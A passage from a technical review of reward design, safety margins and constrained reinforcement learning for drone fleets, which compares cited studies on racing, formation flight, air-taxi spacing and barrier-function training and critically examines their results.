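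Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless more is known about the task. A typical error is to reward a drone for moving towards a goal without a penalty for moving away, which lets it earn points indefinitely by flying in circles.

Knox and colleagues found reward shaping in 13 of 19 papers on self-driving cars. They examined eight papers most closely, and none of those separated the shaping from the true objective or discussed whether the shaping changed the best policy. One reward in the survey penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

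A proximity penalty for drones is open to the same criticism if contact is the only harm that matters. But if the rules of the airspace require 50 metres between drones, coming closer is itself a failure, and its penalty belongs in the true objective. Even when contact is the only harm, the penalty can be useful because real drones drift more and measure distance less accurately than many simulated ones, so the best policy in simulation may leave too little room between real drones. A designer who adds the penalty for this reason deliberately gives up some simulated performance and should report how much.

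### The exchange rate in a drone race

*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 study from the University of Zurich and Google DeepMind, shows how the reward and the training partners together set the risk a policy takes. Its 220-gram quadrotors race three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates, at up to 22 metres per second. Each policy observes its own drone's motion, the next two gates, and the relative position and velocity of every opponent, and issues 50 commands a second.

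The reward at each step is

$$r_t = (d_{t-1}-d_t) - 0.005\,\lVert\omega_t\rVert - r^{\text{prox}}_t + 0.01\,\frac{N-\text{rank}_t+1}{N}.$$

The first term is progress in metres towards the next gate. The second discourages fast rotation, and the last rewards a high place among the $N$ drones. The proximity penalty applies when the nearest opponent is less than 20 centimetres away:

$$r^{\text{prox}}_t = (\lambda v + 1)\,e^{-7\,(x-0.1)/0.1},$$

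where $v$ is the drone's speed, $x$ is the distance to the opponent in metres and $\lambda$ is the proximity coefficient, set to 0.01. A collision with another drone costs $1+\lambda v$ points and normally ends the flight. In one case out of ten, chosen at random, the drone flies on, because real drones sometimes survive a light touch.

At racing speed, about 15 metres per second, a drone earns 0.3 points of progress per step. With a discount factor of 0.985, a crash loses the drone roughly $0.3/0.015 = 20$ points of future progress, while the collision penalty is only 1.15. Because one contact in ten does not end the flight, an average collision loses the drone roughly 19 points in all.

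Saving a tenth of a second brings all later progress forward by five steps, which is worth about 1.5 points. A manoeuvre that saves this much time therefore raises the expected reward if it adds less than about 7.5% to the collision risk. Doubling the collision penalty would lower this limit only to about 7%. Raising the discount factor to 0.995 would lower it to less than 3%, because a collision would then lose the drone much more future reward. A designer might choose the discount factor only to make training work, but here it affects risk more than the collision penalty does.

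Gaining one place in a four-drone race is worth much less. It earns 0.0025 points per step, or about 0.17 points if the drone keeps the place, which justifies a risk of just under 1%.

The proximity penalty is very small until drones almost touch. It is below 0.001 points at 20 centimetres and about 0.03 at 15. At 12 centimetres, it roughly cancels the reward for progress. Most of the incentive to stay further apart than that must therefore come from the reward lost in a crash.

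The researchers also trained policies with different values of $\lambda$ and tested four policies per value in races between four identical drones. Lower values made the drones faster but riskier. The chosen value of 0.01 gave competitive lap times and an average race completion of over 89%, where race completion is the share of the three laps that a drone flies before it crashes or finishes.

### Different training partners

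The study also compared several training regimes:

- **Single-agent training.** The drone learns alone and never observes opponents.
- **Independent PPO.** Four drones learn at the same time, each with its own policy, and always race one another.
- **Self-play.** One drone learns by racing earlier versions of itself.
- **League play.** The drone races earlier versions of itself 75% of the time. Otherwise, its opponents come from a fixed pool of four single-agent policies and sixteen independent PPO policies.

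The drones learned to fly before they raced against others. At first, opponents were invisible and could not be hit, and the gates were twice their final size. The opponents then became visible and solid, and the gates gradually shrank. This order avoids penalising beginners for collisions they cannot yet prevent.

To compare the regimes, the study simulated 64,000 four-drone races. It drew 1,000 line-ups from a pool with four policies per regime and raced each line-up 64 times from different starting positions.

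| Training regime | Average lap time | Race completion |
|---|---|---|
| Single-agent | 4.93 s | Lowest of the four; most races unfinished |
| Independent PPO | 5.02 s | Better than single-agent |
| Self-play | 5.06 s | About 80% |
| League play | 4.96 s | Highest |

League play was safer than self-play and a tenth of a second faster per lap, and only 0.03 seconds slower than single-agent training. Single-agent policies still won the largest share of races, because a drone that ignores its opponents has a good chance of coming first if it survives. The risk of crashing might be worth taking in a competition that rewards only first place, but a delivery company would choose differently because it needs all its drones to arrive.

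In a separate test, each policy raced against copies of itself, with one to eight drones on the course. The average crash rate was 23.30% for league play and 77.99% for single-agent training. This is a reduction of 70%, or 55 percentage points, though the paper describes it as over 50%. When four drones used the single-agent policy, the probability of a collision at the first gate was 85%, because all four chose the same racing line.

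Policies trained with league play completed about 90% of the race with four drones, the largest number used in training. This fell gradually to 56% with eight drones. Policies trained with self-play did equally well with four drones, but their completion rate fell further as the number of drones increased.

### Why varied opponents cost so little speed

Independent PPO policies from the same training run almost never collided with each other, because they had learned compatible racing lines. When each policy raced against copies of itself, race completion dropped to about 60%. Each policy had learned one place in its training group, and all four copies tried to take that place.

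The collision probability $p$ had changed while the penalties stayed the same. If the drone on the left always leaves a gap at the second gate, flying through that gap carries almost no risk, and training rewards it. The same manoeuvre may be very dangerous against an unfamiliar opponent, but training has never penalised it. Training against opponents that behave in different ways penalises such habits, so the policy has to use its observations of the other drones' positions and speeds.

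This also helps explain the small loss of speed. A policy that reacts to its opponents has to give way only when one is close and can fly the fastest line the rest of the time, whereas a fixed habit of flying slowly or keeping wide would slow every lap. The fast single-agent opponents may also have kept league-trained drones from becoming too cautious, since a slow drone would lose places to them. The study does not test this, but it would fit the slower laps under self-play, where a drone met only its own earlier versions.

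Two features of the comparison favour league play. The test pool included single-agent and independent PPO policies, which league play had also trained against, so many of its opponents were at least partly familiar. Lap times also cover only completed laps, which leaves out many of the single-agent drones.

Variety in training was not enough by itself. League play normally uses an attention encoder, a part of the network that can process any number of opponents in any order. When a fixed list of opponents' positions and velocities replaced the encoder, the drones hit gates more often than they hit one another.

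The simulated partners also have to disturb the air as real ones do. A quadrotor pushes air downwards, and another drone flying through this downwash can lose height. In a test with real drones, one flew circles half a metre above another. When its training had included a simple model of downwash, the lower drone kept a steadier height and sped up to get out of the disturbed air. Without that training, it tended to fall behind the upper drone.

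### Races on a real course

The researchers then flew the league-trained policy on real drones without further training. In time trials, it completed all 13 attempts, with a best time of 16.065 seconds for three laps. Marvin Schaepper, five-time Swiss drone racing champion, had a best time of 17.109 seconds.

| Race | Race completion, learned drones | Race completion, pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Two learned drones | 100% | – |
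| Three learned drones | 100% | – |
| Four learned drones | 90.87% | – |
| One learned drone and the pilot | 100% | 53.33% |
| Three learned drones and the pilot | 91.67% | 58.33% |

These results come from very few races. The study counts each drone in a race as one trial, so the 12 trials with four learned drones came from only three races. Three learned drones raced the pilot only four times. In one of those races, two learned drones collided and the pilot finished second. If both drones stopped halfway, that collision accounts for the whole difference between 100% and 91.67%.

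The pilot usually trailed and took more risks to catch up, often hitting a gate or losing control. He and a learned drone touched once in mid-air during the one-on-one races, and he never collided with a learned drone when he raced against three. The learned drones also had better information: a motion-capture system gave them every racer's position and velocity, while the pilot flew by his drone's camera. The races show that the policy could share a course with a human it had never trained with, but there were too few to give a reliable collision rate.

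### A reward built from contour lines

Designers can also build knowledge about good paths into the reward. *A Learning Framework For Cooperative Collision Avoidance of UAV Swarms* (Huang, Zhang and Huang, 2025) does this with an idea from image processing, where algorithms trace the outlines of objects. Its method, reMARL, represents the airspace as a landscape with a peak at each obstacle. Contour lines on a map never cross a peak or one another, so drones that follow different contours should avoid obstacles and each other.

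The reward for each drone is

$$r = -f + r_{\text{form}}\cdot r_{\text{collide}}.$$

The cost $f$ is low for smooth paths that run along the steep edges around obstacles, where the contours lie close together. The term $r_{\text{form}}$ measures how well the drone's direction matches its planned route, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for the opposite. The safety term $r_{\text{collide}}$ is 1 unless the drone comes too close to an obstacle, when it drops to 0 and cancels the reward for staying on route.

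Multiplying the terms avoids having to choose a separate penalty weight, but if a drone has turned more than 90 degrees away from its route, $r_{\text{form}}$ is negative and a collision raises the product to zero. Most of the penalty for a crash must then come from ending the training run, which takes away all later rewards.

In simulations with up to ten drones, reMARL scored higher than five other multi-agent methods, including MAPPO and QMIX, when the fleet had more than a few drones. Huang and colleagues trained the other methods without the contour term, so the result is better evidence for the new reward than for the new algorithm. MAPPO might also have scored higher with that reward.

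They also compared reMARL with a search method that computes paths along the contours directly:

| | Search method | reMARL |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.48 s | 0.006 s |
| Energy cost, estimated from path curvature | 134.88 | 19.72 |
| Smallest distance to an obstacle | 38.70 | 24.78 |
| Smallest distance between drones | 40.31 | 29.45 |

In the simulator, a distance of 20 (in unstated units) counted as a collision. The learned policy was faster and flew smoother paths, but the spare distance beyond 20 fell from 18.70 to 4.78 for obstacles and from 20.31 to 9.45 between drones. Part of this margin was lost because the learned drones sometimes flew between two obstacles where the contours led around them, which also shortened the path. Distances measured in simulation can't guarantee safety, although Huang and colleagues describe it as guaranteed because all the distances stayed above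 20. A real drone might need the lost margin to cope with wind or position errors.

### Searching for the reward weights

Most designers adjust reward weights by hand. Knox and colleagues asked the teams behind the driving papers how they designed their rewards, and all eight teams that answered had used trial and error. Tuning by trial and error can tie the reward to one algorithm and one test scenario, and it may change the acceptable risk without anyone noticing.

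Xie, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-UAV Formation Control with Static and Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance via Reinforcement Learning*, automated part of this process. Three drones had to fly forwards in a triangle, avoid obstacles and give smooth motor commands. The reward was a weighted sum of four scores, one for each of these objectives:

$$R = w_1R_{\text{flight}} + w_2R_{\text{formation}} + w_3R_{\text{obstacle}} + w_4R_{\text{action}}.$$

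In the first stage, Xie and colleagues drew sets of weights at random and trained a separate policy with each, using MAPPO in a simple scenario with three flying balls as obstacles. Each attempt took 100 million simulation steps. They scored each policy by its satisfaction rate, the share of runs in which it met a minimum standard on all four objectives. They chose random search because the result for one objective can rise and fall several times as its weight increases, so a method that relies on steady change may miss good combinations.

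The second stage used the best weights in a harder scenario with ten columns and two balls. The drones first practised without obstacles, then with columns, and finally with columns and balls. The order mattered because drones that had practised only with balls tended to avoid them by flying backwards and then ran out of time. Practice among columns taught the drones to change formation and brake less.

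| Controller | Collision-free completion | Formation error |
|---|---|---|
| Policy from the two-stage search | 89% | 0.278 |
| Swarm-RL, an earlier learned method | 83% | 0.959 |
| R-Mader, a planner | 20% | 4.052 |
| Swarm-Formation, a planner | 8% | 1.353 |

Each learned policy flew 100 test runs, so the difference between 89% and 83% could be due to chance. The improvement in formation is more convincing, although Xie and colleagues had to adapt Swarm-RL, which was not designed for formation flight. They also adapted both planners to the task. Swarm-Formation often stopped controlling a drone when a ball suddenly appeared in front of it, which helps to explain its low score.

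The planners did better on real Crazyflie drones, which faced fewer obstacles. With one thrown ball, R-Mader avoided collisions in eight of ten flights and the learned policy in seven. With two columns and a ball, the learned policy succeeded in eight of ten flights, R-Mader in five and Swarm-Formation in three.

The search lets an operator choose minimum standards instead of weights. This helps if the operator finds it easier to set a minimum distance from obstacles than to decide how many points a metre is worth. But a run that fails the smoothness standard lowers the satisfaction rate as much as one that fails the obstacle standard. Xie and colleagues also did not report testing other weights in the harder scenario, which has both columns and balls, so the best weights for three balls may not be the best there.

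Policies with similar satisfaction rates also behaved differently. When a ball approached, two of them slowed the drones by different amounts, while another made them climb and accelerate. Either response may be safe in open air, but climbing under a bridge or below other traffic could cause a collision. The satisfaction rate from the simple scenario would not have reflected that risk.

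## What does a wider safety margin cost?

Drones can't use the space that another drone keeps clear around itself. Some of the distance between drones is unavoidable, because a drone needs room to react and brake. Engineers can choose the rest, which allows for measurement errors, wind and unexpected moves by neighbouring drones.

### Room to stop or turn

A drone flying at speed $v$ covers $vt$ metres during its reaction time $t$. If it then brakes at a constant rate $a$, it stops after $v/a$ seconds. Its average speed while braking is $v/2$, so it covers another $v^2/(2a)$ metres. The total stopping distance is

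$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The small quadrotors simulated by Choi and colleagues have a top speed of 1 metre per second, brake at up to 0.5 metres per second squared and receive a command every 0.1 seconds. If that interval is the reaction time, the stopping distance is

$$0.1 + \frac{1^2}{2\times 0.5} = 1.1 \text{ metres}.$$

Two such quadrotors meeting head-on each need 1.1 metres to stop, and half a metre must remain between them, so they must start reacting when they are at least 2.7 metres apart. They can observe each other from 4 metres. At half the speed, each needs only 0.3 metres to stop, because the braking distance falls to a quarter.

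The air taxis in the same paper cruise at 57 metres per second, brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared and receive a command every second. The formula gives a stopping distance of $57 + 1{,}625 = 1{,}682$ metres, but these aircraft can't stop in flight because their wings hold them up only while they keep moving. The simulation sets a minimum speed of 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour). Slowing to that speed takes 27 seconds and nearly 1.2 kilometres, and the air taxi is then still flying towards the obstacle.

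It therefore has to turn. For the comfort of passengers, Choi and colleagues limit the turn rate to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) per second, which at cruising speed means a circle with a radius $r$ of 570 metres. To stay a distance $s$ away from a stationary obstacle straight ahead, the air taxi must begin its turn at a distance of

$$\sqrt{s^2 + 2rs}.$$

With the required separation of 1,500 feet (457 metres), that distance is 854 metres, or 911 metres including the reaction time. Two air taxis that approach head-on and both turn right must start reacting when they are about 1,230 metres apart, 11 seconds before they would meet. Turning works only if the air to the side is free, and in a busy corridor another air taxi may be there.

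### How spacing limits traffic

If drones follow one another through a corridor at speed $v$ with a spacing of $s$, the number that pass a given point per second is

$$q = \frac{v}{s}.$$

Choi and colleagues chose a separation of 1,500 feet, from a range of 500 to 2,200 feet in earlier work on air taxis. They estimate that a busy vertiport, where air taxis take off and land, would handle about 125 trips an hour at peak times. The table shows how much traffic each spacing would allow at 57 metres per second.

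| Spacing | Air taxis per hour | Busy vertiports one corridor could serve |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ft (152 m) | 1,350 | 10 |
| 1,500 ft (457 m) | 449 | 3 |
| 2,200 ft (671 m) | 306 | 2 |

Flying faster raises the flow only if the spacing stays the same. Suppose each quadrotor keeps its full stopping distance plus half a metre from the one in front, in case that one crashes and stops dead. The flow is then

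$$q = \frac{v}{0.5 + vt + v^2/(2a)}.$$

| Speed | Spacing | Quadrotors per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.59 m | 1,530 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.80 m | 2,250 |
| 0.71 m/s | 1.07 m | 2,380 |
| 1 m/s | 1.60 m | 2,250 |

The flow peaks at a speed of 0.71 metres per second. Above that, the braking distance grows faster than the speed, so fewer drones get through even though each one arrives sooner. If the drone in front can brake no harder than the one behind, the follower needs only its reaction distance plus the half metre, and the flow keeps rising with speed. That smaller spacing is safe only if the leader never stops abruptly.

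Over an area, spacing counts twice. Drones on a square grid with spacing $s$ each occupy $s^2$, so an area $A$ holds

$$N = \frac{A}{s^2}.$$

One square kilometre holds 400 drones spaced 50 metres apart, or 100 spaced 100 metres apart. Doubling the horizontal spacing therefore cuts capacity to a quarter, and doubling the vertical spacing as well cuts it to an eighth.

Real traffic becomes difficult to manage at densities far below this limit, because drones crossing in different directions can't keep to a grid. With a required separation of 50 metres, Ribeiro and colleagues' learned policy performed worse than Modified Voltage Potential (MVP) at fewer than two drones per square kilometre. In such sparse, random traffic, doubling the required distance doubles the number of encounters per drone. Keeping that number unchanged would mean halving the density rather than quartering it.

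### Radio links that weaken with distance

Spacing can also affect the task directly, because radio links are stronger at short range. *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* reports how much link capacity four simulated drones kept as the collision rule became stricter. A single PPO policy controlled all four drones, which were required to stay 20 metres apart. The table compares the policy's results with those of a genetic algorithm.

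| Collision rule | Average link, learned | Weakest link, learned | Average link, genetic | Weakest link, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions allowed | 21,200 kbit/s | 21,100 kbit/s | 18.1 kbit/s | 7.4 kbit/s |
| Final positions apart | 5.3 kbit/s | 1.8 kbit/s | 16.2 kbit/s | 5.9 kbit/s |
| Apart throughout | 4.9 kbit/s | 1.2 kbit/s | 5.9 kbit/s | 2.6 kbit/s |

The learned policy lost far more capacity at the first tightening than at the second, but most of that first loss would not occur with real drones. In the study's radio model, the capacity it reached with collisions allowed would require the drones to be about a metre apart, compared with about 25 metres under the second rule. The policy had probably learned to stack the drones almost on top of one another, which real drones could not do.

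The strictest rule then reduced the learned policy's average link capacity by another 8% and the capacity of its weakest link by 32%. The overall score, which combines the two, fell by 38%. The genetic algorithm had never found the stacked positions, so its results are a better guide to how much spacing reduces performance. Its average capacity fell by 10% when only the final positions had to be apart and by a further 64% when the rule covered the whole flight. Some of that drop may come from a harder search rather than worse positions, because an algorithm with a fixed number of attempts wastes more of them when most flight paths break the rule.

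### A fixed margin and an adaptive one

*PA-SaR* gives the clearest comparison of safety margins. It tested three planners, all using model predictive control, on a single simulated search robot rather than on drones. The robot moved square by square through rooms and corridors, looking for 12 victims within 300 steps.

After each move, the robot could slip one square in a random direction. Slips were more likely on dangerous ground and less likely where the robot had recently made good observations. The plain planner ignored slipping. The fixed-margin planner let the robot enter a square only if every square it could slip into from there was also safe, which ruled out many narrow passages. The adaptive planner applied the same rule only where it estimated that a slip was possible.

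| Margin | Finished | Finished without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 50.2% |
| Fixed | 35.0% | 34.4% |
| Adaptive | 81.6% | 81.2% |

The adaptive margin prevented collisions with walls and victims as completely as the fixed one, so the fixed margin's extra caution added no protection against them. In runs that both planners finished, the adaptive planner was 13 steps faster than the fixed one and 14 steps slower than the plain one. In the runs it finished from a second set, the adaptive planner needed its margin for only about a third of the moves. In one run, it waited beside a victim who partly blocked a passage, observed the passage until it no longer predicted a slip, and then went through.

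A safety margin can also keep a robot in danger. The planner with the fixed margin ran into fire more often than the plain planner. *PA-SaR* offers an untested explanation. When the robot's own square caught fire, the planner may have rejected the way out because a slip could have carried the robot back into the flames.

Slowness has a similar effect. In a separate test with wider corridors, the planner with the fixed margin had no collisions with walls or victims, while the plain planner averaged 0.2 per run. But when the count also included harm from time spent on dangerous ground, the fixed margin averaged 11.9 harmful events and the plain planner 6.5. The robot with the fixed margin found all the victims in only 36% of runs, compared with 94% for the plain planner, so it probably spent longer on dangerous ground. The two planners also predicted the spread of fire differently, which may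 explain part of the gap.

The adaptive margin depends on how accurately the robot measures dangerous ground. When the measurement error was at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the robot never hit a wall or a victim. When the error could reach 0.4, the robot hit one in 9 of 250 runs, probably because it sometimes mistook dangerous ground for safe ground and switched the margin off. Even then, 75.2% of runs finished without such a collision, compared with 39.2% for the fixed margin with perfect measurements.

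### Caution that follows uncertainty

Tying caution to uncertainty is an older idea. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) applied it to a single quadrotor that learned to fly past an obstacle using camera images. The quadrotor had to collide to learn what a collision looked like, so the aim was to make those early collisions slow.

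A neural network predicted the probability of a collision for each possible manoeuvre, and a planner weighed that probability, multiplied by the square of the speed, against progress. To measure uncertainty, Kahn and colleagues trained 50 networks in simulation on different samples of the same data. The networks agreed in familiar scenes and disagreed in new ones. If $\mu$ is their average output and $\sigma$ the spread, the cautious estimate of the collision probability is

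$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mu+\lambda\sigma)}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. They compared this with a version that added the same constant everywhere instead of $\lambda\sigma$.

Suppose the networks' average output is −4 for both a familiar and an unfamiliar manoeuvre, a collision probability of 1.8%, but the spread is 0.5 for the familiar one and 3 for the unfamiliar one. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate rises to 2.9% for the familiar manoeuvre and 27% for the unfamiliar one, so the quadrotor slows down only for the unfamiliar one. Adding a constant 3 to the average output, regardless of spread, raises both estimates to 27%, so the quadrotor slows down for both.

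In the simulations, constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and left the quadrotor further from its target speed. A constant of 100 made training much safer, but the quadrotor performed the task much worse. Caution based on uncertainty reduced high-speed crashes with a smaller loss of performance. Raising the collision penalty did not make training safer.

The advantage was less clear outside the simulation. A real quadrotor crashed less often with the uncertainty term, especially at high speed, but took longer to approach its target speed. A small radio-controlled car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second and drove about as fast as without the term, but these results come from only two training runs per setting. Kahn and colleagues warn that the robot will always be too cautious if the uncertainty estimate is too high, and may crash at full speed if it is too low.

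### Training with more room than the flight requires

A designer can also build a margin into a policy by penalising drones during training for coming within, say, 100 metres of each other, then requiring only 50 metres in flight. Drones that make a small mistake may then come closer than 100 metres but still stay at least 50 metres apart. The larger zone also produces more losses of separation during training, which could help the policy learn to avoid them.

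The second reason matters because losses of separation are rare in ordinary traffic, so most training experience does little to improve a policy's ability to avoid them. Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2024), in *Analysis of the impact of traffic density on training of reinforcement learning*, tested a related remedy, keeping the required distance at 50 metres and making the training traffic denser than the test traffic.

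Their simulated drones cruised in 16 layers, and a few of them had to climb or descend through the others, which did not react. The baseline was a version of MVP. The tests covered 25 to 300 drones per square nautical mile (about 7 to 87 per square kilometre, over all layers). When the policies trained at the same density as their test, they did worse than the baseline in light traffic and better in the densest:

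| Drones per square nautical mile | Losses of separation per 1,000 manoeuvres, baseline | The same, learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| 300 | 35.0 | 24.5 |

A policy trained at 2,000 drones per square nautical mile, a much higher density than in any test, had fewer losses of separation than the other policies. It also beat the baseline except in the lightest traffic, where the two were about equal. In light traffic its manoeuvres took about as long as those of the other policies, so training at high density did not obviously slow it down. The policy trained at only 25 drones per square nautical mile had learned to wait between layers until the way was clear. In dense traffic, this made its manoeuvres longer and did not keep it safe.

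Vlaskin and colleagues cite this work as a reason to expect training with a larger zone to help. They conclude that doubling the distance in training closed their landing controller's safety gap with MVP, but their test can't establish that. Halving the required distance for the test makes the task easier for any controller, and they report no policy trained at the smaller distance for comparison. The larger zone should also produce fewer extra training examples than Groot and colleagues' method, because doubling the distance only doubles the encounters per drone, while going from 25 to 2,000 drones multiplies them by 80.

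Choi and colleagues instead began training with no safety distance, then increased it to the value used in flight. They report that this made the final policies less conservative, because the drones could learn the task before they had to keep clear of one another. The two approaches could be combined by starting training with no required distance and ending with more than the flight needs, but neither paper tested this.

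A reward can produce a margin too, as the potential field did for the robot arm at the price of a 19% longer path.

### When should a margin vary?

A fixed margin must be wide enough for the fastest drone in the worst conditions. It reduces performance only slightly when drones have plenty of room or all fly at the same speed, as air taxis in a corridor do. Regulators can also check it easily, and drones from different companies can rely on it without exchanging data.

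Speed is the best reason to vary the margin, because drones can measure it accurately and it determines their stopping distance. Quadrotors that need 1.6 metres of spacing at full speed need only 0.59 metres at 0.25 metres per second. Reducing the spacing to match the lower speed would fit about seven times as many in the same area.

Uncertainty is a good reason to widen the safety margin when it varies a lot between places or moments and the drone can estimate it. The search robot met both conditions until its measurements became too poor. Enforcing a minimum distance regardless of the estimate would limit the damage from a wrong one, but would bring back some of the fixed margin's disadvantage in narrow passages.

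Crowding needs more care because it leaves drones less room just as conflicts become more frequent. In a crowd, drones that can hover should shrink their margins only if they slow down to match. The quadrotors can fly at full speed with 1.6 metres between them, and at half speed with 0.8 metres. Air taxis can't slow down enough for this, so the number entering the corridor has to be limited instead.

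Keeping aircraft farther apart in crowded airspace can save time. Choi and colleagues simulated 16 air taxis in two crossing corridors and penalised an air taxi for approaching others only when at least two were already close. Compared with air taxis trained the same way without the penalty, these spread out more widely around the crossing, but their average travel time was 661 seconds instead of 781. The share of time steps with a loss of separation was also lower, at 0.056% instead of 0.129%. The test supports adding room where several aircraft meet, but it does not show how a fixed margin would have performed.

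## What do constraints and safety filters add, and what do they cost?

Penalties and safety margins affect how often drones collide, but neither sets a limit. Engineers can set one during training by having the algorithm search for the best policy that keeps violations, averaged over many flights, below a chosen rate. They can also add a safety filter, which checks every command in flight and corrects unsafe ones.

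### A limit instead of a price

In constrained training, the algorithm maximises the reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and the cost $c_t$ is 1 if drones are too close at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. With a constraint, the designer chooses the acceptable risk and the algorithm finds the matching penalty, so the designer doesn't have to guess how large a fixed penalty should be.

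It usually does this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a penalty weight that changes during training. The policy learns from the combined reward $r_t - \lambda c_t$. After each batch of flights, the algorithm compares the average cost $\hat C$ with the limit and adjusts the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat C - d)\right),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The weight rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls once the policy stays below it. MAPPO-Lagrangian is the version for several drones trained with MAPPO.

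The weight can overshoot because the policy takes time to respond. Suppose the limit is 0.02 collisions per flight, the policy averages 0.10, and the step size $\eta$ is 100. The weight then rises by 8 points per update. If it starts at zero and the policy takes 20 updates to change its behaviour, the weight reaches 160, even if 50 would have been enough. The drones may then avoid each other so widely that they stop delivering. With no collisions, the weight falls by only 2 points per update, so it takes another 55 updates to get back to 50, and it may fall too far before collisions return. A smaller step size reduces these swings, but the policy then exceeds the limit for longer.

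Choi and colleagues note that, under certain assumptions, training is guaranteed in theory to find the best policy that meets the limit. In practice, training is often unstable because the policy is not yet the best one for the current weight and the weight itself is inaccurate.

### Why a limit on the average is no guarantee

Suppose two policies each average 0.2 time steps of violation per flight. Under the first, 1% of flights have a violation lasting 20 steps, while under the second, 20% of flights have a violation lasting one step. Both policies meet the same limits on average violation time, but an operator who has to investigate every incident would have 20 times as many under the second.

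Mestres and colleagues distinguish a limit on the average cost from a limit on the probability that a flight has any violation. A strict enough limit on the average also enforces the limit on the probability. Suppose the cost is the number of time steps in violation, and the operator wants violations in at most 1% of flights. Limiting the average to 0.01 violating steps per flight guarantees this, because every flight with a violation has at least one such step. But if violations typically last 20 steps, the same limit allows them in only about 0.05% of flights, and the policy may give up performance for far more safety than the operator wanted.

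Both limits apply to the training traffic as a whole, so a policy could meet either one and still fail on most flights through one busy junction if those flights are a small share of the total.

### Checking each training update

Mestres and colleagues extend a method from 2025 that replaces the multiplier with a rule for each training update. Let $V$ be the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit, which is negative if the policy is below it. The algorithm first works out which change to the policy would improve the reward fastest. It then makes the closest change $\xi$ that satisfies

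$$aV + \nabla V\cdot\xi + \tfrac{b}{2}\lVert\xi\rVert^2 \le 0,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. A policy far below the limit can change in almost any direction. A policy at the limit can change only in ways that reduce violations.

Mestres and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a policy that starts below the limit never exceeds it by more than an allowance for estimation errors. However, the proof requires more flights per update than the experiments used. If the cost lies between −1 and 1, estimating $V$ to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 88,000 flights per update. Estimating the gradient takes even more, because that number grows with the size of the neural network.

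They also limited an average cost instead of the probability of a violation, because limiting the probability directly tended to stall learning. The cost limit was designed to imply the probability limit, but discounting weakens that link. Their training flights lasted 10 seconds, with 100 decisions a second. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the proof would guarantee only that the violation probability stays below about 2,300 times the intended limit. For any intended limit above about 0.04%, that bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

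The method worked better in practice than the proof implies. Mestres and colleagues trained a single Crazyflie drone to reach changing targets among obstacles, some of which moved towards it. The drone violated few safety constraints throughout training and earned only slightly less reward than with ordinary PPO, which was less safe. They compared the method with Lagrangian training only on a humanoid robot learning to squat, where the method was safer and performed very similarly. A well-chosen fixed penalty did about as well as the new method, but the right weight varied a lot between tasks, so the new method's main advantage was that it needed less tuning. They did not test whether this advantage applies to a fleet of drones.

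### Several drones carrying one payload

*Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, So and colleagues, July 2026) compared several kinds of constrained training on the same task. (The first author is Jaeyoun Choi, not the Jason Choi of the air-taxi study.) Three to eight simulated drones carried a payload on cables to a target position and orientation. They had to avoid one another, keep themselves and the payload clear of obstacles, and stay near the points where their cables were attached. The safety rate was the share of drones that met all these limits throughout a run.

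The researchers tested fixed penalties, a penalty that rose twice during training, MAPPO-Lagrangian, and a method called DGPPO (discrete graph control barrier function proximal policy optimization). DGPPO trains an extra network to predict the worst moment still to come. If $h$ is positive whenever a drone breaks a limit, the network estimates

$$V(o_t) = \max_{k\ge t} h(o_k)$$

from the drone's current observation $o_t$. A value of zero or less means that the drone should stay safe if it continues to follow the policy. During training, the algorithm uses these predictions to filter out policy updates that would break a limit. Because $V$ depends on the worst moment, a long quiet flight cannot make up for one bad second, as it can under a limit on the average.

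All the policies were trained with three to five drones. DGPPO kept a high safety rate and a competitive reward at every team size, including six and eight drones, and balanced the two better than the Lagrangian versions. The best fixed penalty performed similarly overall, but when the payload had to arrive within 10 centimetres of its target, DGPPO succeeded in 84% of runs on average, compared with 59% for that penalty.

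The comparison may be unfair to Lagrangian training. In two of the three Lagrangian versions, the multiplier's step size was one ten-millionth. If the algorithm updated the multiplier once in each of the 100,000 training steps, and the measured violation was 1 each time, the multiplier would have moved by just 0.01, making those two versions little different from fixed penalties.

DGPPO's learned predictions did not guarantee safety either. In a separate test with five drones, without added sensor noise or lost messages, its safety rate was 76.2%. So at most 76.2% of runs were free of violations, and fewer were if the violations were spread over many runs. Some violations may have been drones straying from their attachment points rather than colliding.

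The study also proves that safety in simulation carries over to continuous flight if each limit includes an allowance for tracking error. In the simulation, the centres of two drones had to stay at least 18 centimetres apart. The real drones flew 20 centimetres apart, with average tracking errors mostly between 3 and 5 centimetres. These errors exceed the 2-centimetre margin, so the proof does not cover flights at that spacing.

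A control barrier function (CBF) can also serve as a penalty. In *AttentionSwarm*, Tadevosyan, Serpiva and colleagues (2025) replaced the Lagrange multiplier with a neural network that sets the penalty weight according to the drones' situation. Their method treats safety as a soft constraint and does not block unsafe commands, although they describe the safety as formally guaranteed. Two Crazyflie drones landed successfully in 87% of attempts and took 23 seconds, compared with 80% and 21 seconds for the team's earlier SafeSwarm controller.

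### A 30-metre rule for relay drones

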